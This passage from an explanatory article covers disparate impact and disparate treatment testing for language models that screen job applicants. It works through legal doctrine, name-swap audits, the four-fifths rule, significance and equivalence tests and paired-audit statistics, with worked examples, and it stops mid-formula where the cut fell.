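# Disparate Impact Testing Methods in Evaluations of Language Models

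## Disparate treatment, disparate impact and language model evaluations

Disparate impact testing measures whether a practice that makes no mention of race, sex or another protected characteristic still disadvantages one group more than another. Its methods come from United States discrimination law and from social science. Regulators and plaintiffs compare an employer's hiring rates for different groups. Researchers send out pairs of matched applicants who differ only in race or sex. When an applicant's race isn't recorded, analysts estimate it from surname and address. When a practice excludes one group more than another, they look for an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm. These methods were developed for human decision-makers, but researchers now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can read a job application and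 score it.

The law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, a warehouse that refuses to hire women engages in disparate treatment. If it instead hires only people over six feet tall, it turns away more women than men, which is disparate impact unless height matters to the work. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two by intent, describing disparate impact as the result of policies that "are not intended to discriminate" but in fact do disproportionate harm.

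### The doctrine and its three steps

The Supreme Court created the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Fourteen of the station's 95 employees were Black. Until 1965, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments that employed only white workers. When the company ended that policy, it required a high school diploma for any transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day the new civil rights law took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. A few months later, it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, with pass marks that about half of all high school graduates would have missed.

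Duke Power's diploma and test requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no racial purpose behind them. But the 1960 census showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. White employees without diplomas who had joined before that requirement took effect continued to do the work and win promotions.

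The Court ruled for the workers. The company had offered to pay two-thirds of the cost of high school training, but the Court held that good intent does not excuse a requirement that holds a minority group back and is unrelated to ability to do the job. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity," which the employer has to show. He also wrote that the law does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

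That law is *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and a claim now goes through three steps:

1. The complaining party demonstrates that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
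3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by demonstrating that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

"Demonstrates" here means both producing evidence and persuading the court. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion at the second step with the plaintiff, but Congress later overrode that ruling. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trace the third step to a 1975 case, where the Court first described it in passing before lower courts made it standard. They find broadly the same sequence in housing and credit law. They also note that some courts after *Griggs* expected the employer to prove that no acceptable alternative existed, which would make alternatives part of the second step as well. The Justice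 Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), keeps the three steps but reads them much more narrowly.

A disparate treatment claim does not go through these steps. Under Title VII, a plaintiff need only show that race or sex was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also played a part. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, so the defences available to an employer depend on which kind of discrimination the evidence supports. An employer can justify a disparity in hiring rates by proving that its test predicts good work, but it cannot justify a proven preference for white applicants that way.

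### What a behavioural evaluation measures

A behavioural evaluation gives a model controlled inputs and measures its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it the default way to assess such systems. It is fast and cheap, and it needs no access to the model's internals. But they stress that two models can produce identical outputs by very different computations, so good results on one set of inputs may not carry over to the next.

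This weakness matters more for some questions than for others. To find out whether a screening model passes fewer women than men, an evaluator needs only the outputs for a realistic pool of applicants. Whether the model rejects women because they are women is a causal question, so the evaluator has to change the input and see whether the output changes. It is easy to repeat this test on a language model far more times than a human recruiter would tolerate. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) ran 42 prompts with 40 different names, 100 times each, for 168,000 responses.

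What the output means depends on what people use the model for, and three uses need separating.

In one use, the model decides about applicants or produces a score that someone else uses to decide. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests this use by having fourteen models score paired résumés against real US job postings. This use has a favourable outcome, such as an interview, and a selection rate, which is the share of a group's members who receive that outcome. All three steps of a disparate impact claim can apply if an employer relies on the result.

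In some evaluations, a user asks the model for advice about a named third party. Haim and colleagues asked what to offer someone for a used bicycle, who would win a chess match and what starting salary to propose to a new lawyer. The model answers with a price, a salary or a probability. It doesn't select or reject anyone, but a tester can still compare the average figures that different names receive. Whether the law applies depends on how someone uses the answer. If a manager pays the salary that the model suggested, the suggestion has become part of the employer's pay decisions, which Title VII covers. Bicycle prices and chess predictions fall outside employment, housing and credit, where disparate impact law mainly applies.

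In the remaining use, the model answers a user whose identity it can infer. ChatGPT, for example, can store a user's name and draw on it in later conversations, and Pi, another chatbot, asks for a first name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness to such users "first-person fairness", to distinguish it from fairness to the people whom a system ranks. They argue that people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, so most of the possible harm may lie in this use. But they note that requiring equal selection rates makes sense only where a decision sorts people. Helping someone write a story involves no such decision. A tester can instead replay the user's first message under a different name and compare the answers. Only the first message is suitable, because a changed reply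 might have led the user to write something different next.

So varying the name works in all three uses, but comparing selection rates works directly only in the first. Much of the published testing varies names. A small difference in results between names does not mean that a model has no disparate impact, though readers often interpret it that way. Two invented examples of a model that screens job applicants show why.

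### Two worked examples

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. The model rejects everyone with a career gap and passes everyone else. Twenty of the A applicants and 50 of the B applicants have a gap, so the selection rates are 80% and 50%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, which here is 50/80, or 0.625. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

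A name-swap test compares two versions of an application that differ only in the name. The model rejects applicants with a career gap and passes those without one, whatever the name. The name gap, the difference in favourable outcomes between the two versions, is therefore zero. A tester who relied on that figure would clear a model that rejects half of group B.

The diploma rule in *Griggs* worked the same way. Giving a Black worker at Duke Power a white worker's name would not have given him a diploma. In economics, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) make the same distinction in *Systemic Discrimination*, separating the direct effect of group identity on a decision from the indirect effect of discrimination elsewhere. An earlier version of their paper (2022) uses criminal records as an example. If the police treat racial groups differently, an employer with a race-neutral rule about records will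 still hire equally qualified people from those groups at different rates.

The career-gap rule is not automatically unlawful, because the disparity satisfies only the first step and the employer may be able to show that recent experience matters for the job. The plaintiff must also identify a particular practice, which is difficult when a language model's rules are not written down. A tester who suspected career gaps could quickly find the rule by adding and removing them in otherwise identical applications. If the practice can't be identified this way, Title VII lets a plaintiff treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That provision might well apply to a model whose reasons nobody can separate.

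The second example reverses the result. Of the 100 applicants in each group, 60 in group A and 70 in group B deserve to pass on merit. The model passes all 60 from group A but only 60 of the 70 from group B, rejecting the other ten because of their names. Both selection rates are 60%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the B applications had A names, 70 would pass instead of 60, so the name gap is 10 points.

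| | Career-gap rule | Penalty for B names |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 80% | 60% |
| Selection rate, group B | 50% | 60% |
| Impact ratio | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| Name gap on B's applications | 0 points | 10 points |

Although the totals are equal, the model cost ten people an interview because of their names, and Title VII protects "any individual". Comparing only the deserving applicants would expose the problem, since 100% of them pass in group A and about 86% in group B. But that comparison requires an independent measure of merit, which testers seldom have. Selection rates are popular partly because they don't require one. An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that error rates are hard to estimate from data in which selection has already taken place.

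Whether a penalty on names counts as disparate treatment is disputed. Haim and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, it does not, because a name correlates with race but is not race. In their view, a name-swap test reveals a possible disparate impact, and someone still has to examine whether it is justified. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), on statistical methods for detecting discriminatory employers, takes the opposite view, that courts would probably regard any use of distinctive names in hiring as a pretext for discrimination. The second position seems more plausible for hiring, where it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to score an applicant by name. On either view, the selection rates in this example would not reveal the penalty.

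A little arithmetic shows how the two tests are related. The difference between the selection rates of A and B is the sum of two parts:

rate difference = (A's applications under A names − B's applications under A names) + (B's applications under A names − B's applications under B names)

The first bracket compares what is in the applications, with the type of name held fixed. The second is the name gap, measured on B's applications. For the career-gap rule, the sum is (80 − 50) + (50 − 50) = 30 points. For the name penalty, it is (60 − 70) + (70 − 60) = 0. A rate comparison measures the total, while a name-swap test measures only the second bracket. The career-gap rule produces a 30-point total with no name gap, and the name penalty produces a 10-point name gap with a total of zero, so neither test can replace the other.

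Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested for both disparate impact and disparate treatment on the same data. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. When they counted only a 5 as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When they also counted a 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups passed at nearly the same rate. These estimates were imprecise and could not distinguish a preference in the model from a difference between the applicants. To separate the two, they changed names, pronouns and similar signals in the applications and had eight models score the altered versions. The models generally scored the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones.

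They then removed the names and pronouns from the real applications and had them scored again. The impact ratios barely changed. Names therefore seem to have accounted for little of the disparity in selection rates, but this does not rule out discrimination as a cause of the rest, because models could still infer race and sex quite accurately from the redacted applications. A model that never receives a name will pass any name-swap test, and Gaebler and colleagues say that passing in this way would offer only "limited assurances".

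The second example also resembles a real finding. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied models that summarise résumés for hiring and found that changing only the name shifted the scores of some individual résumés, but these effects disappeared in the group averages. Unlike in the invented example, no merit gap was masking a penalty. Detecting the effects requires comparing scores résumé by résumé.

The methods therefore answer to different parts of the law:

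- Rate comparison serves the first step, by measuring whether a practice produces a disparity.
- The paired audit, of which the name-swap test is one form, serves a disparate treatment claim, outside the three steps.
- Proxy inference, the estimation of a person's probable group from other data, also serves the first step, by supplying group labels that nobody recorded.
- The search for alternatives serves the third step and, on the reading that Black and colleagues defend, the second.

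Proxy inference matters because a rate comparison requires group labels. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported race for their applicants and had to code it by hand from interview videos. The employer's main burden at the second step requires different evidence, about the work itself, such as whether teachers with a career gap teach any worse.

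## Turning model outputs into selection rates and testing the difference

Comparing selection rates requires a yes-or-no outcome for each applicant. A language model produces text, so someone has to decide which text counts as selection. The tester then has to work out whether the difference in rates between two groups is larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter.

### From text to outcomes

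The simplest method is to ask the model for a decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. A program took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply and discarded replies with neither. This does little harm if such replies are rare and equally common in every group. But if a model declines to judge one group's applicants more often, discarding those replies can raise that group's selection rate, even though those applicants did not advance.

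Scores need a cut-off. Suppose a model scores 100 applicants from each of two groups on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 or 2 | 20 | 20 |

If the employer interviews only applicants with a 5, the selection rates are 10% and 4%, and the impact ratio is 0.40. If a 4 is enough, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.75. If a 3 is enough, both rates are 80% and the ratio is 1.0. The Texas teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied showed much the same pattern.

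Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that an employer could therefore pick a cut-off that equalises selection rates while the ranking still favours one group. With a cut-off of 3, the disparity disappears from the screening stage but returns if a recruiter reads the successful applications in order of score. A tester should use the employer's real cut-off, or report the ratio at every cut-off if the employer hasn't chosen one. Some employers interview down the list until someone accepts an offer, or treat the score as one consideration among several, so no single cut-off describes what they do.

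When an employer takes the best *k* applicants, the cut-off depends on the applicants' scores. In the table, the top 14 are the applicants who scored 5, ten from group A and four from group B. The top 20 would add six of the 56 applicants who tied on 4, so the impact ratio would depend partly on how ties are broken.

Another option is to count any score above the median of the whole test set as favourable, as New York City's bias audit rules do for tools that produce scores. The median here is 3, so scores of 4 and 5 count and the ratio is 0.75. All testers then follow the same procedure, but the cutoff may not be one that anyone uses. An employer who interviews only applicants who score 5 would see a ratio of 0.75 in the audit, but its actual ratio would be 0.40. The median also changes with the test set, so the same score can be favourable in one set and unfavourable in another.

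Free text is harder to turn into selection rates. A model might write a paragraph about each candidate for a recruiter to read, and Raghavan and Kim consider rate comparisons ill-suited to such systems. A tester can still create an outcome by asking the same question about every text, such as whether it recommends an interview. The answers can come from people, another language model, or a keyword search.

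A grader who sees the applicant's name may react to it. Suppose the model writes identical recommendations for groups A and B, and the grader accepts 70% of those with group A names and 56% of those with group B names. The ratio of selection rates is 0.8, and the whole disparity comes from the grader. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral placeholders before grading removes most of the problem, and giving the grader the same text under different names measures the grader's bias. A keyword search doesn't react to names, but it misses recommendations in unexpected wording, which will bias the comparison if the model words its recommendations differently for different groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They scored open-ended answers with a keyword rule and acknowledge that they did not independently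 validate it.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Under the regulations (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives an example with hiring rates of 60% for White, 51% for Black, 48% for Hispanic and 45% for American Indian applicants. Dividing the other rates by the White rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants falls below the threshold. The agencies called the rule a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious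 discrepancies and said it was not a legal definition.

The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer's ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule even though its rates differ by only half a percentage point. The second employer's rates differ by 17 points, but it passes with a ratio of 0.81. A ratio of rejection rates would make the second employer look much worse than the first, because it rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants.

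The rule also ignores the number of applicants. Suppose a model passes every applicant with a probability of 50%, whatever their group, and a tester tries it on 20 people from each of two groups. One group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time by chance. The rule can also miss a real difference in a large sample. A model that passes 60% of one group and 49% of another satisfies the rule, even with 10,000 people in each group, when chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule can produce large errors in both directions.

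### The two-standard-deviation test

Courts have therefore also considered whether chance could explain a disparity. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court examined the selection of grand jurors in Hidalgo County, Texas, where 79.1% of the population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. Drawing names at random would have produced about 688. Random drawings vary, and the standard deviation measures by how much:

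√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that, in samples this large, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a school district near St. Louis, where 15 of 405 newly hired teachers were Black. With the city of St. Louis included, 15.4% of teachers in the area were Black, so random hiring would have produced 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the share was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which comparison was right.

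Both cases compared one group's numbers with a known share of a population, and both concerned purposeful discrimination. To compare two groups of applicants, analysts use a related formula:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. z is the gap between the rates, measured in standard deviations. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a z beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time. In 2019, the OFCCP, the Labor Department office that monitored federal contractors, treated a z of 2 or more as statistically significant. For groups of fewer than 30, it used Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability directly, without a large-sample approximation. Fisher's test also suits top-*k* selection because it treats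 the total number selected as fixed.

### Three cases and practical significance

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is about 2.1, so both tests indicate a disparity.

With the same rates but only 20 applicants in each group, 12 A applicants and 9 B applicants pass. The ratio is still 0.75, but z drops to about 0.95, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. If one fewer A applicant and one more B applicant had passed, the ratio would have been 0.91.

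Suppose a model passes 60% of the 10,000 applicants in one group and 58% of the 10,000 in another. The ratio of selection rates is 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold, but z is about 2.9. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand.

| | 60 of 100 against 45 of 100 | 12 of 20 against 9 of 20 | 6,000 of 10,000 against 5,800 of 10,000 |
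|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Below four-fifths? | Yes | Yes | No |
| z | 2.1 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Beyond two standard deviations? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 1 to 29 points | −16 to 46 points | 0.6 to 3.4 points |

The tests disagree because the ratio measures only the size of a disparity, while z also grows with the number of applicants. Four times as many applicants at the same rates will double z. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim note that the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) repeats, for AI tools, that the four-fifths rule is no substitute for a significance test.

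Practical significance means that a disparity is large enough to matter. OFCCP generally would not pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the disparity was both statistically and practically significant. But according to a training handout from NILG (2026), an employers' association, there is no agreed measure of practical significance. The last column of the table illustrates the difficulty. A gap of two percentage points seems trivial, and Raghavan and Kim warn that large datasets expose small, idiosyncratic biases that may not justify legal action, but 200 more people from group B would have passed if the model had selected them at group A's rate. An employer that fills a few posts a year could reasonably ignore a gap of that size, but it is harder to dismiss for a vendor whose model screens applicants for thousands of employers. Reporting the gap, the ratio and the shortfall in people lets readers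 judge whether the disparity matters.

### Errors peculiar to testing models

These formulas assume that each observation is a separate applicant, which testers of language models can easily overlook. A tester with 50 résumés per group can query the model 200 times about each and collect 10,000 answers per group. Those answers show quite precisely how the model treats these 50 résumés, but they are much less informative about how it would treat other résumés.

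The standard correction estimates how many independent applicants the answers are worth:

effective sample size = mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Suppose each group has m = 50 résumés, the model is queried k = 200 times about each, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same résumé. If a résumé always gets the same answer, ρ is 1 and the group's 10,000 answers provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much as about 100, and more queries about the same résumés won't raise that figure. With selection rates of 60% and 58%, z is 2.9 if all the answers are treated as independent, but 0.29 if ρ is 0.5.

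A tester can deal with this by treating the résumé or the job posting as the unit of analysis. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* scored 24,024 pairs of candidates, four for each of 6,006 postings. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole postings with replacement 2,000 times and recalculating the gap each time. Its conclusions held, which is unsurprising with so many postings. Vohra and Ravikiran used 480 applications in each of three domains, all built from 12 profiles under 40 pairs of names. When they removed each profile in turn, their main estimates barely changed. This check guards against one odd profile distorting the result, but 12 profiles still provide limited evidence about applicants in general.

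Randomness in the model's answers is a separate problem. Models generate text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely option. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran also used zero but caution that this doesn't guarantee identical answers, because two of the services they used added randomness they couldn't control.

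A temperature of zero also works as a hidden cut-off. If a model has a 52% chance of answering "yes" to one résumé and a 48% chance for another, at temperature zero it always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, which exaggerates a small difference. If the chances are 95% and 60%, both résumés always get a "yes", which hides a large difference. So it makes sense to test a model at the temperature the employer uses.

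Testers also tend to run many comparisons across groups, prompts and models. If no disparity exists, each test at the 5% level has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, and 14 independent tests will produce at least one about half the time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models for racial gaps and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, the gaps for two models, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were no longer significant. This correction is strict, so it also misses more real differences. Vohra and Ravikiran applied a milder one, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, to 36 comparisons. It limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. Neither correction helps if a tester tries 20 prompts and reports only one, which is a good reason to choose the main comparison before collecting data, as Vohra and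 Ravikiran did.

The four-fifths rule also produces more false alarms as the number of groups grows, because it compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. If a model passes every applicant with a probability of 50%, and there are eight groups of 50 applicants (such as four racial groups divided by sex), chance alone will typically put the highest rate near 60% and the lowest near 40%, a ratio of about two-thirds. The 1979 guidance required comparisons between the sexes and between racial groups, but not between subgroups such as Black women and White men. Leaving out subgroups reduces false alarms but can hide discrimination against one of them. The agencies did say that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

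### When a test finds no difference

A z below 2 means that chance could explain the gap, not that the model treats the groups alike. If the model selects 12 of 20 candidates from group A and 9 of 20 from group B, the confidence interval runs from a gap of 16 points in group B's favour to one of 46 points in group A's. Justice Stevens argued similarly in his *Hazelwood* dissent that, even if the lower benchmark was right, hiring 15 Black teachers where one would expect 23 still tended to prove discrimination and did nothing to help the district rebut the charge.

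A tester can calculate a study's detection floor, which is usually the smallest true difference in selection rates that the test would detect at least 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For selection rates near 50%, the floor is about 44 percentage points with 20 applicants per group, 20 points with 100, and 2 points with 10,000. A study with 100 applicants per group would miss a true difference of 15 points more than 40% of the time.

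That calculation assumes that the analysis works as intended. To check, a tester can plant a disparity of known size in the data, for example by changing ten of every hundred group B outcomes from "yes" to "no", and see whether the analysis recovers it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in rankings, they recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the confidence interval included zero, so the method could not reliably detect effects that small. Planting a disparity in the data tests only the analysis, and the prompts may still be unlike those that would lead the model to discriminate in practice.

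A tester needs an equivalence test to support a claim that two groups fare alike. The tester fixes a margin in advance and concludes that the difference is negligible only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. Commonly, this means the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely within the margin. Suppose the margin is five points in either direction. If a model selects 12 of 20 in one group and 9 of 20 in the other, the interval runs from −11 to 41 points, so the test cannot establish equivalence. If the rates are 60% and 58% in groups of 10,000, the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the gap is statistically significant but small enough to pass.

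The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. A margin based on the four-fifths rule would allow a 12-point gap when the higher selection rate is 60%, which is far too large for a claim of equal treatment. Vohra and Ravikiran based their margin on effects reported in an earlier study. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of that size for Black applicants. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could detect were larger than the margin, so they could neither detect nor rule out such a penalty.

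### Whose selection rate?

Even a precise selection rate applies only to a particular set of applicants. Raghavan and Kim argue that a model can pass or fail a disparate impact test only on a given dataset, since one that selects two groups at equal rates in New York City may not do so in Atlanta. In a lawsuit over past hiring, the natural dataset is the people who applied. The 1979 guidance defines an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in the job, and excludes anyone who later withdraws.

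The résumés in a synthetic test set don't come from real applicants, so whoever creates the set decides how many people in each group have a degree, a long work history or a career gap. The model that rejects everyone with a career gap had an impact ratio of 0.625 only because more of the B applicants had gaps. If equal numbers in both groups had gaps, the ratio would be 1.0. A name-swap test makes the groups' qualifications equal by putting every résumé under names from both groups.

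Past applicants are a better basis, but they have to match the future pool in education and work history as well as racial make-up. Developers who want a good result can add well-qualified people from the group that does badly, or keep the dataset so small that no difference reaches significance. A low disparity doesn't show that a model is any good, since one that chose applicants at random would select all groups at about the same rate.

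Sometimes it isn't clear who belongs in the pool. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter, without anyone having applied. Suppose seven of the ten come from group A and three from group B. If the pool is everyone on the platform, and the groups are equally large, the impact ratio is 0.43. If the pool is only people with the right qualifications, and 70% of them come from group A, the ratio is 1.0. A firm that tests its own product can choose the pool that gives the better ratio.

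## The paired audit and the argument built on it

In a paired audit, the tester supplies both applicants, which avoids arguments about who belongs in the applicant pool. The two differ only in a protected characteristic, so if one kind of applicant keeps succeeding where the other fails, qualifications can't explain the difference. Researchers and campaigners used the method on landlords and employers for decades before anyone tried it on a language model, and they argued at length over what it proves.

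### From housing testers to written applications

In March 1978, a nonprofit group in Richmond, Virginia, sent two employees to ask Havens Realty about apartments. According to their complaint, Sylvia Coleman, who is Black, asked on three days that month and heard each time that nothing was available. Kent Willis, who is white, asked on the same days and heard that there were vacancies. Both were testers, people who pose as renters or buyers to collect evidence of discrimination.

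The trial court dismissed their claims, ruling that they lacked standing (the right to sue) and had sued too late. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Coleman had standing as a tester. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a dwelling is unavailable when it is available. The false answer was therefore an injury in itself, even if she expected it and never meant to rent. Willis had received a truthful answer, so he had no such claim. Coleman's tester claim still failed because she had missed the Act's 180-day deadline.

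Researchers used the same design to study hiring. They matched pairs of testers on height, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for several days to interview alike. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), list the weaknesses of this approach. Training can't make two people identical. The testers also knew what the study was about (in one case the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination), so they may have acted in ways that produced the result they expected. Testers are also expensive, so most studies used only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could account for much of the result.

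An audit can use written applications instead of in-person testers. Researchers in Britain were sending such applications to employers by 1970 or earlier, although some of the early studies gave the two groups different schooling. Economists call this method a correspondence study, and the name-swap test of a language model derives directly from it.

### Two field experiments

In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They adapted real résumés from job search websites and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker set. To find distinctive names, they used Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped the names that people misidentified. Most employers received two strong and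 two weak résumés, and one résumé of each pair had a Black-sounding name. The researchers then counted messages inviting the applicant to an interview.

Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The gap was 3.2 percentage points, and the impact ratio was 0.67. The study estimated that a White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience. Résumé quality also mattered more for White-sounding names, whose callback rate rose from 8.5% for weaker résumés to 10.8% for stronger ones, compared with a rise from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

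The experiment sent at most four résumés per advertisement, so it could show discrimination in the market but provided little evidence about any one employer. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), designed theirs to detect discrimination by particular firms. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications over about a week, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair.

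Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The ratio is 0.92, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. But companies differed widely. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Men and women fared equally on average, but some companies discriminated against women and others against men.

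### The paired estimator

Each pair in an audit has one of four outcomes. Both versions succeed, only version A succeeds, only version B succeeds, or neither does. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs through a model, with these results:

| | Version B succeeds | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version A succeeds | 300 | b = 60 |
| Version A fails | c = 40 | 600 |

Version A's selection rate is 36% and version B's is 34%. The 300 pairs in which both succeed add equally to the two rates and cancel out, so the gap depends only on the pairs that split:

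gap = (b − c)/n = (60 − 40)/1,000 = 2 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester asks how evenly the split pairs divide. If the name made no difference, each would be as likely to favour B as A. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even division:

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 20²/100 = 4.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result is just significant at the 5% level. An exact calculation, which treats the 100 split pairs as coin tosses, gives a probability of 5.7%, just above that threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 4 points.

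Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by differences between résumés, which is most of the variation in outcomes. The paired analysis finds a gap of two standard deviations, but treating the same outcomes as 2,000 unrelated applicants would give a gap of less than one.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted their results by advertisement. Employers favoured the White applicants for 111 of the 1,323 advertisements and the Black applicants for 46. For the other 1,166, they treated the applicants equally, nearly always by calling nobody. McNemar's statistic for those counts is about 27, far larger than chance would produce.

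The number of split pairs matters as well as the difference between b and c. The gap is also 2 points when b is 20 and c is zero, or when b is 510 and c is 490, but in the first case every split pair favours A, and in the second the outcome changed in every pair. With human employers, a split can mean that the recruiter had already found enough people to interview. With a model, the tester can check for splits unrelated to the name by submitting each file twice under the same name. If 8% of files get different answers when nothing has changed, about 80 of the 100 split pairs could be random variation, divided evenly, and the remaining 20 would all be applications that did worse under a B name. If the answers never vary, the name changed the outcome for all 100 applications, with 60 doing worse under a B name and 40 under an A name. The gap is the same in both cases.

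### The Heckman-Siegelman objection

Pairing makes the two applicants equal on paper. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that this isn't enough, because employers also care about qualities that no application records. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists. Even if employers believe that the two groups are equally good on average, a belief that one group varies more is enough to cause these errors.

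Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), sets out the argument formally. Suppose an employer calls an applicant whose total quality, on paper and unseen, seems to exceed a threshold. Then

probability of a callback = Φ[(q + γ − t)/σ]

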